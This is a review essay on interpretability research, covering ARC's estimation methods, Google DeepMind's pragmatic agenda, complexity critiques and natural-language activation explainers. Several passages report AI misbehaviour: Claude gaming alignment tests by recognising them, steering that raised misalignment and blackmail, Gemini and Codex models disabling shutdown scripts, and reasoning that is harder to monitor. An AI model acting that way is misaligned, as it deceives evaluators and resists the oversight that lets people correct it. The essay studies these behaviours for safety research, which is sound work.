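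ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a network with random weights without running the network. Suppose a neuron in the first layer has weights 0.6 and 0.8 and no bias, and its inputs are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its weighted sum then also has mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so its average output after the ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Later layers are harder because neurons that share inputs are correlated, so the algorithm tracks means, variances, correlations and some more complicated statistics from layer to layer.

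On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of ARC's algorithm beat sampling over a very wide range of amounts of computation. Some reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was greater for rare outputs. An output with a probability of one in 100,000 will probably not appear in a thousand samples. With a comparable amount of arithmetic, the algorithm sometimes estimated, to within 30 per cent, probabilities a hundred times smaller than sampling could detect. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas.

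These are good results about estimation, but a network with random weights has no learned mechanism to explain. ARC acknowledges that its methods depend on the randomness. In a trained network, statistics that the algorithm ignores may become important, and the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. Finding that advice corresponds to explaining the network, and ARC expects it to be much harder.

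### Counting bits

Minimum description length, a principle from statistics, offers another way to measure an explanation. It prefers the one with the smallest total of

length of the explanation + length of everything the explanation gets wrong or leaves out

Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 possible input pairs. Each answer takes about 6.8 bits to write down, so a full list takes about 87,000 bits. Suppose a rule is right about all but 100 pairs. Each correction takes about 13.6 bits to identify the pair and 6.8 bits to give the answer, so all 100 take roughly 2,000 bits. The rule is therefore better than the list if we can state it in less than about 85,000 bits. A vague rule does badly on this measure because it needs many corrections, which add to its total length.

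ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, applies a similar count called surprise accounting. It adds the surprise in the explanation to the surprise that remains given the explanation. One network has ten weights and picks the smaller of two numbers, with an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. To explain it, ARC checked the signs of all ten weights and whether four of them were larger than 1 in magnitude (14 bits), made four comparisons (4 bits), and confirmed that two pairs of coefficients matched to within 1 part in 2,048 (22 bits). These total 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no more than the bits of selection that training put into it, and thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

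The count quickly becomes harder to reduce as networks grow. ARC thinks it more or less understands a network with 32 weights, but despite substantial effort it has not managed to understand one with 432, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. The researchers worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons do, and they built a larger network by hand on the same idea that is right 99 per cent of the time. But they couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the handmade one.

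Shortness alone is also a poor guide to how much a description explains. An ARC researcher, writing in June 2026, gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed would reproduce its weights exactly. Anyone who used that description would have to repeat the whole training run, and would still not know how the network chooses a move. The compact-proofs approach avoids this problem by measuring length in steps of computation instead of symbols. The researcher tentatively suggests a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

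### What a good score leaves out

A bound on accuracy doesn't explain how a network behaves. The 95.3 per cent guarantee for the largest-number networks allows for mistakes on nearly 800,000 sequences, and it doesn't show what the network does on them. Nor does a tight bound show understanding by itself, since brute force gives the tightest bound of all, even for a network that has memorised its answers. Gross and colleagues reply that the method can bound any formally defined measure of performance, and ARC has the probability of catastrophe in mind. This makes the method much more widely applicable, but the result still covers only the chosen measure on the chosen distribution of inputs. Mistakes in an explanation that don't affect the measure will go unnoticed.

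A short proof may also be unreadable. Gross and colleagues did learn from their proofs, for example that the path around the attention head hardly depends on the last number. But ARC expects explanations of large networks to be as big as the networks and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would take these explanations as input and return an estimate. ARC acknowledges that its approach may not deserve the name "interpretability". The approach could still make models safer, but people would have to trust the estimator without understanding how it reached its estimates.

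Matolcsi worries most about facts that a model learned from data. Nothing inside a language model explains why "Obama" follows "Barack", so an explanation has to assume it. But if an explanation may also assume that the model behaves well when asked to, it explains nothing that matters for safety. In a 2026 reply to the post, a researcher who had returned to ARC said that ARC now wants to assume only facts about the input data, preferably simple ones, and to derive everything the network does from them. "The model always behaves nicely" would be far too complicated to count as a simple fact. The new plan makes it clearer what an explanation may assume, but ARC has yet to test it on a trained model.

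All these proofs concern tiny networks, and ARC is stuck on one with 432 weights whose task a language model can do easily. ARC's ambitions are much larger. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) points out that, if the conjecture is true, one could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. Paul Christiano, in *Returning to ARC* (2026), defends the plan as two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, since mathematicians and physicists have almost always found one for surprising results. He puts the chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network below 50 per cent. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and if the approach fails, he sees a significant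 chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

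## The case for judging interpretability by what it helps people do

Neel Nanda, who did most of the analysis of modular addition, now advises most interpretability researchers to work on other things. He leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and in December 2025 he and seven colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the post Gao replied to. The team now picks problems it thinks people must solve for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well, and judges methods by whether they help solve those problems.

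Earlier that year, Nanda had told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he used to think interpretability had a low chance of helping enormously with safety, but now thought it had a high chance of helping moderately.

### Why the team changed course

They were disappointed with progress towards full reverse-engineering, including their own. Some obstacles are familiar from GPT-2, such as components that take over when others fail. Newer obstacles come from the models that matter most for safety, which now write long chains of reasoning, use software tools and work through many exchanges. These models choose each token partly at random, and everything they write becomes input for the next step. A circuit that explains one token therefore covers one step of a process that may have thousands.

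The team suspects that networks have some readable structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Past successes came from the readable structure, and researchers have made little progress on the heuristics. Wiblin pointed out that these heuristics could hide deception. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* draws a similar conclusion and recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several.

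Work on sparse autoencoders also changed how the team measures progress. For the first half of 2024, it tried to rebuild activations more accurately from a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what an improvement meant in practice, such as whether a fall in error from 20 to 15 per cent would let people trust a safety check based on those features. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says he didn't learn much in those six months. The team learned more once it tried to use the features for particular jobs. The features were good for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but simpler methods did better when the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

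Meanwhile, models had started to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in their training, so researchers could study behaviour that had previously been mostly hypothetical. Google DeepMind considers reverse-engineering one of several approaches worth trying, but thinks an additional researcher would probably do more good on other approaches, partly because AGI might be only two to five years away.

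### North Stars and proxy tasks

Most of the problems that worry the team concern future models, which nobody can experiment on yet, so it works with two goals. The *North Star* is a goal that would leave people better prepared for AGI, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. The *proxy task* measures progress towards the North Star on today's models. For that goal, researchers could take a model that behaves better when it recognises a test and try to suppress the effect. A proxy task is good enough if success would make them believe they were closer to the North Star.

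A proxy task can test understanding. For instance, researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and challenge colleagues to find it. More simply, they can derive a prediction from an explanation and check it. Some of the team had claimed that a single direction in the activations controls whether a chat model refuses a request. If so, deleting that direction should make the model answer requests it would normally refuse, and it does. The team wants these predictions to be about behaviour. If steering with a vector makes a model blackmail people more often, that is better evidence than a feature whose label mentions tests. The bracket circuit in Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers also passes this kind of test, because it correctly predicted mistakes on long lists.

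A *focused project* starts with a North Star and a proxy task. For two researchers whom the team supervised, the North Star was to control what a model learns from flawed data. As a proxy task, they tried to stop a model from learning a misleading cue present in every training example, without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they found they could do this by removing the directions for the unwanted concept from the model's activations during training.

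An *exploratory project* starts with curiosity and looks for a task later. Two other researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model its developers had built it from. The models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model could also do this reasonably well once given the "Wait". The researchers guessed that the extra training had mostly taught the model when to backtrack. To test this, they let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

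Researchers can spend months on interesting questions without getting anywhere, so the team sets rules for exploration. Researchers should start with a setting that resembles future systems in important ways. Small algorithmic models and GPT-2 small don't qualify because their quirks may not generalise, so projects on them need an unusually good justification. Researchers should also set a time limit, often two weeks for this team. If they haven't found a task that confirms their insight by then, they should move on or extend the limit once. Nanda took a week and a half to work out how his network added, so his project would have met the deadline, but his choice of network would have been hard to justify.

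The team starts every project with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probing. It develops new methods only when these fail, but it would welcome a complicated method that demonstrably worked, including one from ambitious reverse-engineering.

### A model that recognised its tests

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's usual alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

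Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. They recorded the activations for a prompt that implied a test and for one that implied a real user, then subtracted the second from the first. If the activations were (3, 1) for the test and (1, 1) for the real user, the vector would be (2, 0), and subtracting it from an activation of (2.5, 4) would leave (0.5, 4). This reduces whatever distinguished the two prompts and leaves the rest unchanged. When the team subtracted the actual vector, Claude's measured misalignment rose to about 8 per cent.

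The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside Claude, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than a single pair of prompts. Google DeepMind concludes that useful work doesn't require deep understanding.

The experiment is a good reason to distrust the 0 per cent, but the 8 per cent is harder to interpret. The vector might also contain something related to misconduct, so subtracting it could cause bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but thinks it is important to check. Lindsey also found that several vectors stopped Claude from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, so the result depends on the choice of vector. The tests are also contrived, so the 8 per cent is not an estimate of how often Claude misbehaves in real use.

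### A model that blocked its own shutdown

Google DeepMind's other main example didn't involve looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of easy maths problems on a computer when it received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked in the prompt to allow the shutdown, and this looked like self-preservation.

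The researchers began by reading what Gemini wrote before it acted. It wrote that its instructions were to finish the problems and that it couldn't do so if the machine shut down. Sometimes it wrote that the script might be a puzzle and that dealing with it might be the real task. Nanda compared Gemini's behavior to that of a coding assistant that postpones a software update for half an hour because it is ten minutes from finishing a job.

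But written reasoning can mislead. In another study, models sometimes contradicted themselves about which of two elements has the higher atomic number when the researchers reversed the order of the elements, and the written reasoning never mentioned the order. So the team studying Gemini used its reasoning only to form a hypothesis, which they tested by changing the prompt. When the prompt said that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, resistance fell to zero. Telling Gemini that another model would take over the task had the same effect. Gemini even let the shutdown happen when the prompt said that after the task the operators would wipe the machine, delete the model and replace it with a better one.

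The last variation is the most informative because it gave a model that was trying to survive a strong reason to interfere, but gave no such reason to one that was only trying to finish its task. The explanation may not fit other models, though. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even after the clarification. Google DeepMind couldn't investigate these models because they are closed, but guesses that models specialised in coding tend to look for puzzles to solve.

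### A standard for the whole field

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want the field to adopt usefulness as a core criterion. They call work actionable if its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. The purpose might be to make a model safer or more accurate, or to help a doctor decide when to overrule a diagnosis.

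They grade work on how precisely it specifies an action and how well it shows that the action helps. They give Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 circuit low marks on both, though they value it as groundwork, and give high marks on both to a project that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Researchers get little reward for such demonstrations. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, reviewers marked 21.8 per cent of submitted papers as not actionable enough.

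Orgad and colleagues would compare interpretability methods for changing a model with prompting and fine-tuning, because researchers often compare these methods only with other interpretability methods. The methods should also work in other settings and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. Faithfulness remains a criterion. For example, if researchers think they have found the component that compares items when a model sorts a list, intervening on it should swap two chosen items. Explanations for users should be understandable and consistent, and should help people work better. Work for regulators should make monitoring models cheaper or easier.

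They end with a checklist for researchers:

1. Define a specific problem that the work should eventually help to solve.
2. Identify who would act on the findings.
3. Propose concrete actions.
4. Where possible, carry out the action and demonstrate its effects.
5. Test the method in realistic settings, with large models and natural data.
6. Judge the results by the criteria above, starting with the comparison with standard methods.

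Google DeepMind's team focuses mainly on AGI safety. Orgad and colleagues also count better performance as a success, which some safety researchers see as a dual-use problem. But Orgad and colleagues' definition covers only work that tries to explain or analyse a model, while Google DeepMind's team is also willing to use a model's internals without explaining anything.

### Whether usefulness is the right guide

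One commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that thinking about impact, comparative advantage and ten-year payoffs steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work. The examples of Newton and Darwin also leave out the curious people whose work led nowhere, which makes them less persuasive.

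Google DeepMind's team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. The team still expects that researchers' tastes already lead them to do too much of it. It has no figures for this and admits that it is hard to tell how many people work on ambitious reverse-engineering.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, warns of Goodhart's Law, which holds that a measure becomes a worse guide once people optimise for it. Google DeepMind's own example is a lie detector that reacts only to explicit thoughts like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss strategic deception. The team's remedy is to keep looking for flaws in its proxies and replace those that fail.

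That remedy has limits, because nobody can check a proxy against models that don't exist yet. Another commenter gave the example of prefilling, where a researcher writes the start of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. This can expose secrets today, but a more capable model may notice the trick. The commenter would therefore train test models to have the properties expected of future ones, such as awareness of prefilling. Nanda prefers to study real models wherever they already show the relevant behaviour, because artificial ones may have their own quirks.

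Judging research by metrics can also discourage work on understanding models. A steering vector may improve a safety score without helping anyone understand how the model works, while a correct account of a mechanism may not improve any score. If the two compete on scores, people will stop working on the mechanism, even if understanding it would have proved more useful later. Google DeepMind's position raises this concern because the company wants to judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on tasks. Google DeepMind can reply that a correct prediction counts as a result, but it also wants the finding to matter for safety, and much basic science would not meet that condition.

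### The defence of curiosity

Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, compares the field to Venetian glassmaking. In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano were doing practical and extremely valuable work making lenses for spectacles. When Galileo built a telescope in 1609 and showed the Venetian senators ships fifty miles away, they saw its military potential and doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because people now have an example of intelligence besides their own, and they can take this one apart to study what thinking, belief and meaning are.

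Bau's lab also does practical work. It studies how to detect deception in AI and how to help people learn from AI, and he considers helping people learn the most important of its aims. When a reader objected that Galileo was pursuing one of the great questions of his time, not acting out of idle curiosity, Bau agreed and revised the essay. This brings him closer to Google DeepMind, which accepts that someone seeking scientific knowledge has less need of a North Star but still needs objective tests. They still disagree, mostly about how many researchers should pursue questions with no foreseeable use, and for how long.

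Lindsey's team works in a more exploratory way than Google DeepMind advises. It takes an interesting question and tries things until it understands the answer. The work on Claude's tests began when the team wondered what would happen if it steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. In another project, the team spent a month or two without a clear goal, trying to understand what the "Assistant" character in a chat model is. The researchers eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character, and could then test whether keeping it strong made the model harder to manipulate. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but is wary of focusing on them during the research.

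Google DeepMind's main example of pragmatic interpretability came out of fairly free exploration. The company attributes this to Lindsey's team having unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where a curious person is likely to find something. That is plausible, but it means the time limits are a precaution for people without those advantages rather than a general rule for good research.

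### What the teams have done since

The Google DeepMind team has since studied where Gemini's behaviour comes from. In updates listed by Engels, a co-author of the 2025 post, the team traces many of the model's safety-relevant properties to supervised fine-tuning, a stage of training in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The team then worked on filtering those examples.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team had shifted from a long-term programme aimed at full understanding to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now investigates real incidents, including ones in which AI systems attacked real people's computers, and still does some basic science.

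One of its reasons weakens the case for starting with a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If these trends continue, studies like the one on shutdown will become less reliable, and researchers will have a practical reason to look at activations.

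Others have become more hopeful about explaining networks directly. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that much of the field, including Cammarata and colleagues in *Zoom In*, misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent are with later improvements to the architecture and no change in the model's size or training data. Cammarata thinks people can now understand most neurons even in language models with trillions of parameters, but calls this a working hypothesis. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Nanda objects that this stretches the word "readable" too far. If Cammarata is right, superposition is a much weaker reason to give up on reverse-engineering.

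## The case that large networks are too complex to reverse-engineer

Even if Cammarata is right that people can interpret most single neurons, a list of what each one responds to doesn't explain how billions of them work together. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone will explain this for a large model, and they recommend spending less on reverse-engineering and studying models at a higher level instead.

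### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott start from complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another through weak, non-linear connections. Scientists rarely explain such systems part by part. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the air, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Neural networks are complex systems too, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think their complexity makes them powerful. People can't fully explain their own choices either. A driver who picks one of two similar parking spaces often can't say why, because too many small influences played a part. A large model's behavior may be hard to explain for the same reason.

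The next part of the argument is that advanced models are too large for a person to understand in full. Their weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what a model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. A summary of the main features would leave out exceptions. Much of a model's complexity is needed for cases that no simple rule covers, and these are often the dangerous ones.

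The comparison with the weather is weaker than it looks. A forecaster can replace billions of air molecules with a temperature and a pressure because the molecules are interchangeable. A network's weights are not interchangeable, and nobody knows in advance which averages would be informative, so high-level methods have this difficulty too.

The point about size rules out only a short explanation, and Olah had already warned readers not to expect one. An explanation a thousand times shorter than a terabyte would still run to about 170 million words. Nobody could read it all, but engineers could look up the part they needed. A large network can also have a short description. Nanda and colleagues trained a network with more than 200,000 weights to do addition, and closely approximated its output with a formula that has five fitted numbers. But most of what a language model does probably doesn't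 follow a simple rule the way addition does.

An explanation that accounts for most of a network's performance may still miss the exceptions that matter. In the discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a sceptic imagines replacing a model with an explanation of it and measuring how well the explanation predicts text. Much of any text is easy to predict, so even GPT-2 small achieves most of GPT-4's performance on this measure. The sceptic roughly estimates that an explanation capturing slightly less than 98 per cent of GPT-4's performance would do no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation capturing 90 per cent might therefore miss everything that makes GPT-4 more dangerous. The other participant found this compelling, but thought that the gap between the models came mostly from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. Researchers could study those places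 without explaining everything else, but they would have to find them first.

### The record of failed methods

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from experience. They say a decade and a half of research has produced almost no returns, although their earliest example is from 2015, only ten years before the article. They list five disappointments, not all of which count against reverse-engineering.

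Saliency maps don't belong on the list, because Olah named the field partly to set it apart from them. The article cites a test in which the maps barely changed when researchers randomised a model's layers. That test first appeared in 2018, not 2020, and some saliency methods passed it. Olah and colleagues never relied on feature visualisations (images optimised to excite a neuron) alone, though these can be strange and hard to interpret.

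The article's other three examples are fairer. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they switched to another dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. The components they identified (attention heads and MLP layers, not the "group of neurons" the article describes) did worse when the format of the questions changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests, and Google DeepMind gave them lower priority.

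Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by contrast gives examples of interpretability leading to better models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of analysing image classifiers to design one that was then the best available. Later, research on induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text, led to better designs for a rival to the transformer. Potts counts almost any careful analysis of a network as interpretability, and Hendrycks and Hiscott use an equally broad definition when they count saliency maps among its failures. Both lists would be shorter if they included only work on circuits.

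### Two critiques from 2023

Two well-known critiques come from an earlier stage of the field. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, Stephen Casper complained that researchers chose toy problems that suited their tools over problems that engineers needed to solve. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie examined the ways the field was supposed to make AI safer, such as detecting deception, and found almost all of them unconvincing. A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* largely sympathised but thought that Segerie was too quick to dismiss less ambitious uses of a model's internals, and that some speculative research is worth funding before anyone can say how it will be useful.

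Since then, companies have begun to examine the internals of commercial models before releasing them, as Anthropic did when Claude recognised its tests. Casper's complaint no longer applies to the whole field, but it still applies to some of the most exact work. Gao and colleagues trained their sparse transformers to be easy to analyse, and the network that ARC explained most fully has ten weights. Segerie's doubts about detecting deception have held up better, since nobody has shown a method that reliably finds it in a model trying to hide it.

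### A chip with every connection known

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understood completely. The chip was used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed it under a microscope and mapped its wiring, so a simulation could reproduce the state of all 3,510 transistors, the switches that do the computing. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the equivalent of an animal's behaviour.

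In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording did the equivalent of an ablation study on a simulated chip. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three video games still got as far as drawing its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of 186 others stopped only one game. Transistors carry out simple operations that any program might need, such as steps in adding binary digits, so none of the 186 is dedicated to a particular game such as Donkey Kong, though the ablation results might suggest it.

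Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although those transistors didn't directly set it. A method that sorted transistors by their connections found several types, but the chip physically has only one. Another method compressed all the activity into six signals, some of which tracked the chip's clock and whether it was reading or writing memory. These signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip works. None of the methods led to the textbook explanation, which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit, and saves the result.

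Jonas and Kording knew every connection in the chip and could run any experiment they liked, but their methods could not produce concepts such as "register" or "adder". They write that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them.

This weakens one of Potts's replies to the complexity argument. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on, because networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". The chip was also closed and deterministic, and people designed all of it, whereas nobody designs the algorithm a network learns.

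Access to a system is more useful when researchers also control what it is doing. Jonas and Kording say that disabling transistors would have been far more informative if they could have chosen the exact code the chip was running, but they only observed it starting up three games. Researchers who use activation patching on language models have that control, because they can choose two prompts that differ in a single fact. Neuroscientists can't do this with a brain. The study is therefore a good reason to distrust ablation on broad, uncontrolled behaviour, but it is less relevant to activation patching.

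Researchers still lack a list of the concepts a language model might use, which makes the model harder to reverse-engineer. Nanda could work out how his network added numbers because mathematicians already knew the identities for adding angles. Once he suspected that the network used them, he could test the idea precisely.

### Finding and using a direction

Hendrycks and Hiscott would start with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach they call representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. Researchers look for a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then use that direction to detect the concept or change the model's behavior.

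Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give a simple recipe, which they applied to 58 concepts in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For each concept, they used 64 pairs of passages that contrast in whether the concept is present. Suppose the concept is volcanoes, and the activations for the two kinds of passage differ on average by (3, 4). This vector has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives the direction *v* = (0.6, 0.8). To measure how strongly the concept is present in an activation of (5, −2), one computes 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = 1.4. To make the model think more about volcanoes, one replaces each activation *h* with

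*h* + *αmv*

where *m* is the typical length of an activation at that layer and *α* sets the strength. If *m* is 10 and *α* is 1, the activation becomes (5, −2) + (6, 8) = (11, 6), and the measurement rises to 11.4.

The recipe doesn't always work. Bazzani and Mossing dropped one concept, xylophones, because adding its vector didn't make Qwen generate text about xylophones. A direction can separate two sets of passages without having the expected effect on the model.

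Hendrycks and Hiscott say that representation engineering has made models more honest, helped them resist attacks and removed dangerous knowledge. They also point out that models often keep most of their behaviour after losing entire layers, and conclude that single components can't be very informative. Such redundancy does make experiments on single components misleading, but Wang and colleagues discovered an example of it, GPT-2's backup heads, by studying components. Representation engineering also has more in common with reverse-engineering than their argument suggests, because it works with directions in the activations, which are what Olah and colleagues meant by features. It doesn't explain how the model computes a direction or what later layers do with it, so nobody could be sure whether the vector that made Claude misbehave in its tests represented only awareness of being tested.

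### Descriptions in words

Researchers can use a direction to check only for something they have already thought to look for. Newer methods turn activations into text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In their example, a model has learned to get the user to guess the word "tree" without saying the word itself, and the oracle reveals it.

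*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that resembles a sparse autoencoder with text in the middle instead of a list of features. One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. Another, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and predicted activations. The trained pairs explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

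That objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. To make it readable, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries in which Claude guessed what a language model would be thinking about at that point. This is partly why the descriptions sound like reports of a model's thoughts.

Descriptions of activations do capture something that affects behaviour. In one experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took descriptions of one of its activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activations, it gave odd numbers more often. Adding a random vector had less effect. However, the set-up was delicate, and the original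 behaviour didn't seem to appear through Anthropic's public interface.

### Whether the descriptions are true

The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description included a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions were more often right about general themes than about specifics, and they advise reading for recurring themes.

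Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced specific claims in a released verbaliser's descriptions with false ones and found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2 per cent of the original claims. The test misses some real dependence, so the true figure is probably higher, but the reconstruction clearly depends mostly on the overall gist. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a sentence can identify an activation while describing it wrongly, just as the nickname Tiny can identify a very tall man to his friends.

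More training doesn't necessarily make the descriptions more accurate. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour with training but also gained more unsupported details, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions of how Qwen solved maths problems got worse after early training, even as reconstruction kept improving. They then had another model reward true claims and penalise false ones. This made the descriptions more accurate when used as a short final stage, but mostly made them vague when used throughout training.

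A true description may also come from the verbaliser's own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested earlier methods on factual questions, such as a country's currency. With Llama 3, the better method averaged 64 per cent, the same as the model given only the text. They then trained a verbaliser on facts about invented people, facts the model under study had never seen. The verbaliser got up to 50 per cent of the answers in a category right, although the activations couldn't have contained the answers.

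Natural language autoencoders did better on a related test. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen to guess a writer's native language or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read the autoencoders' descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. So the descriptions can reveal information that a model has but can't report when asked.

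However, a model can represent information without using it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising behaviours from real conversations and tested their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. They then asked an AI agent to predict which edits would change a behaviour. Descriptions of the model's activations from activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders did not improve on the agent's predictions from the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but when the edit did change the behaviour, they explicitly connected the two in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

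The same tools had helped uncover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models, so the tools may be better at finding a hidden fact than at explaining ordinary behaviour. The agent also wasn't allowed to intervene on the activations, because that would have been too close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

Karvonen and colleagues had more success when they trained models to predict how edits would change their own answers. The models improved on new behaviours and on prompts from a different source. They may have learned only which kinds of edit tend to matter, so the improvement doesn't show that they were drawing on knowledge of their own internals. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models to answer questions about their internals, such as which inputs activate a given direction. The training answers come from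 existing interpretability methods, so the models can also learn those methods' mistakes.

### What a partial account can do

In 2025, Potts conceded that interpretability had not yet come close to making AI safer. When GPT-4o became excessively flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had used a circuit to find or fix it. Potts said a real contribution from interpretability in such a case would have convinced him.

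Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported something close to that the following year. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the user wrote "vodka", and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, so they searched the data and found such examples. The descriptions only had to suggest where to look, so they didn't have to be accurate in every detail.

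This is good evidence that a partial account can be useful, but Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept it without changing their minds about reverse-engineering. Nobody traced a circuit to find the faulty data, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their method can't currently reveal the algorithms a model uses.

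## The case for explaining how training produces a mechanism

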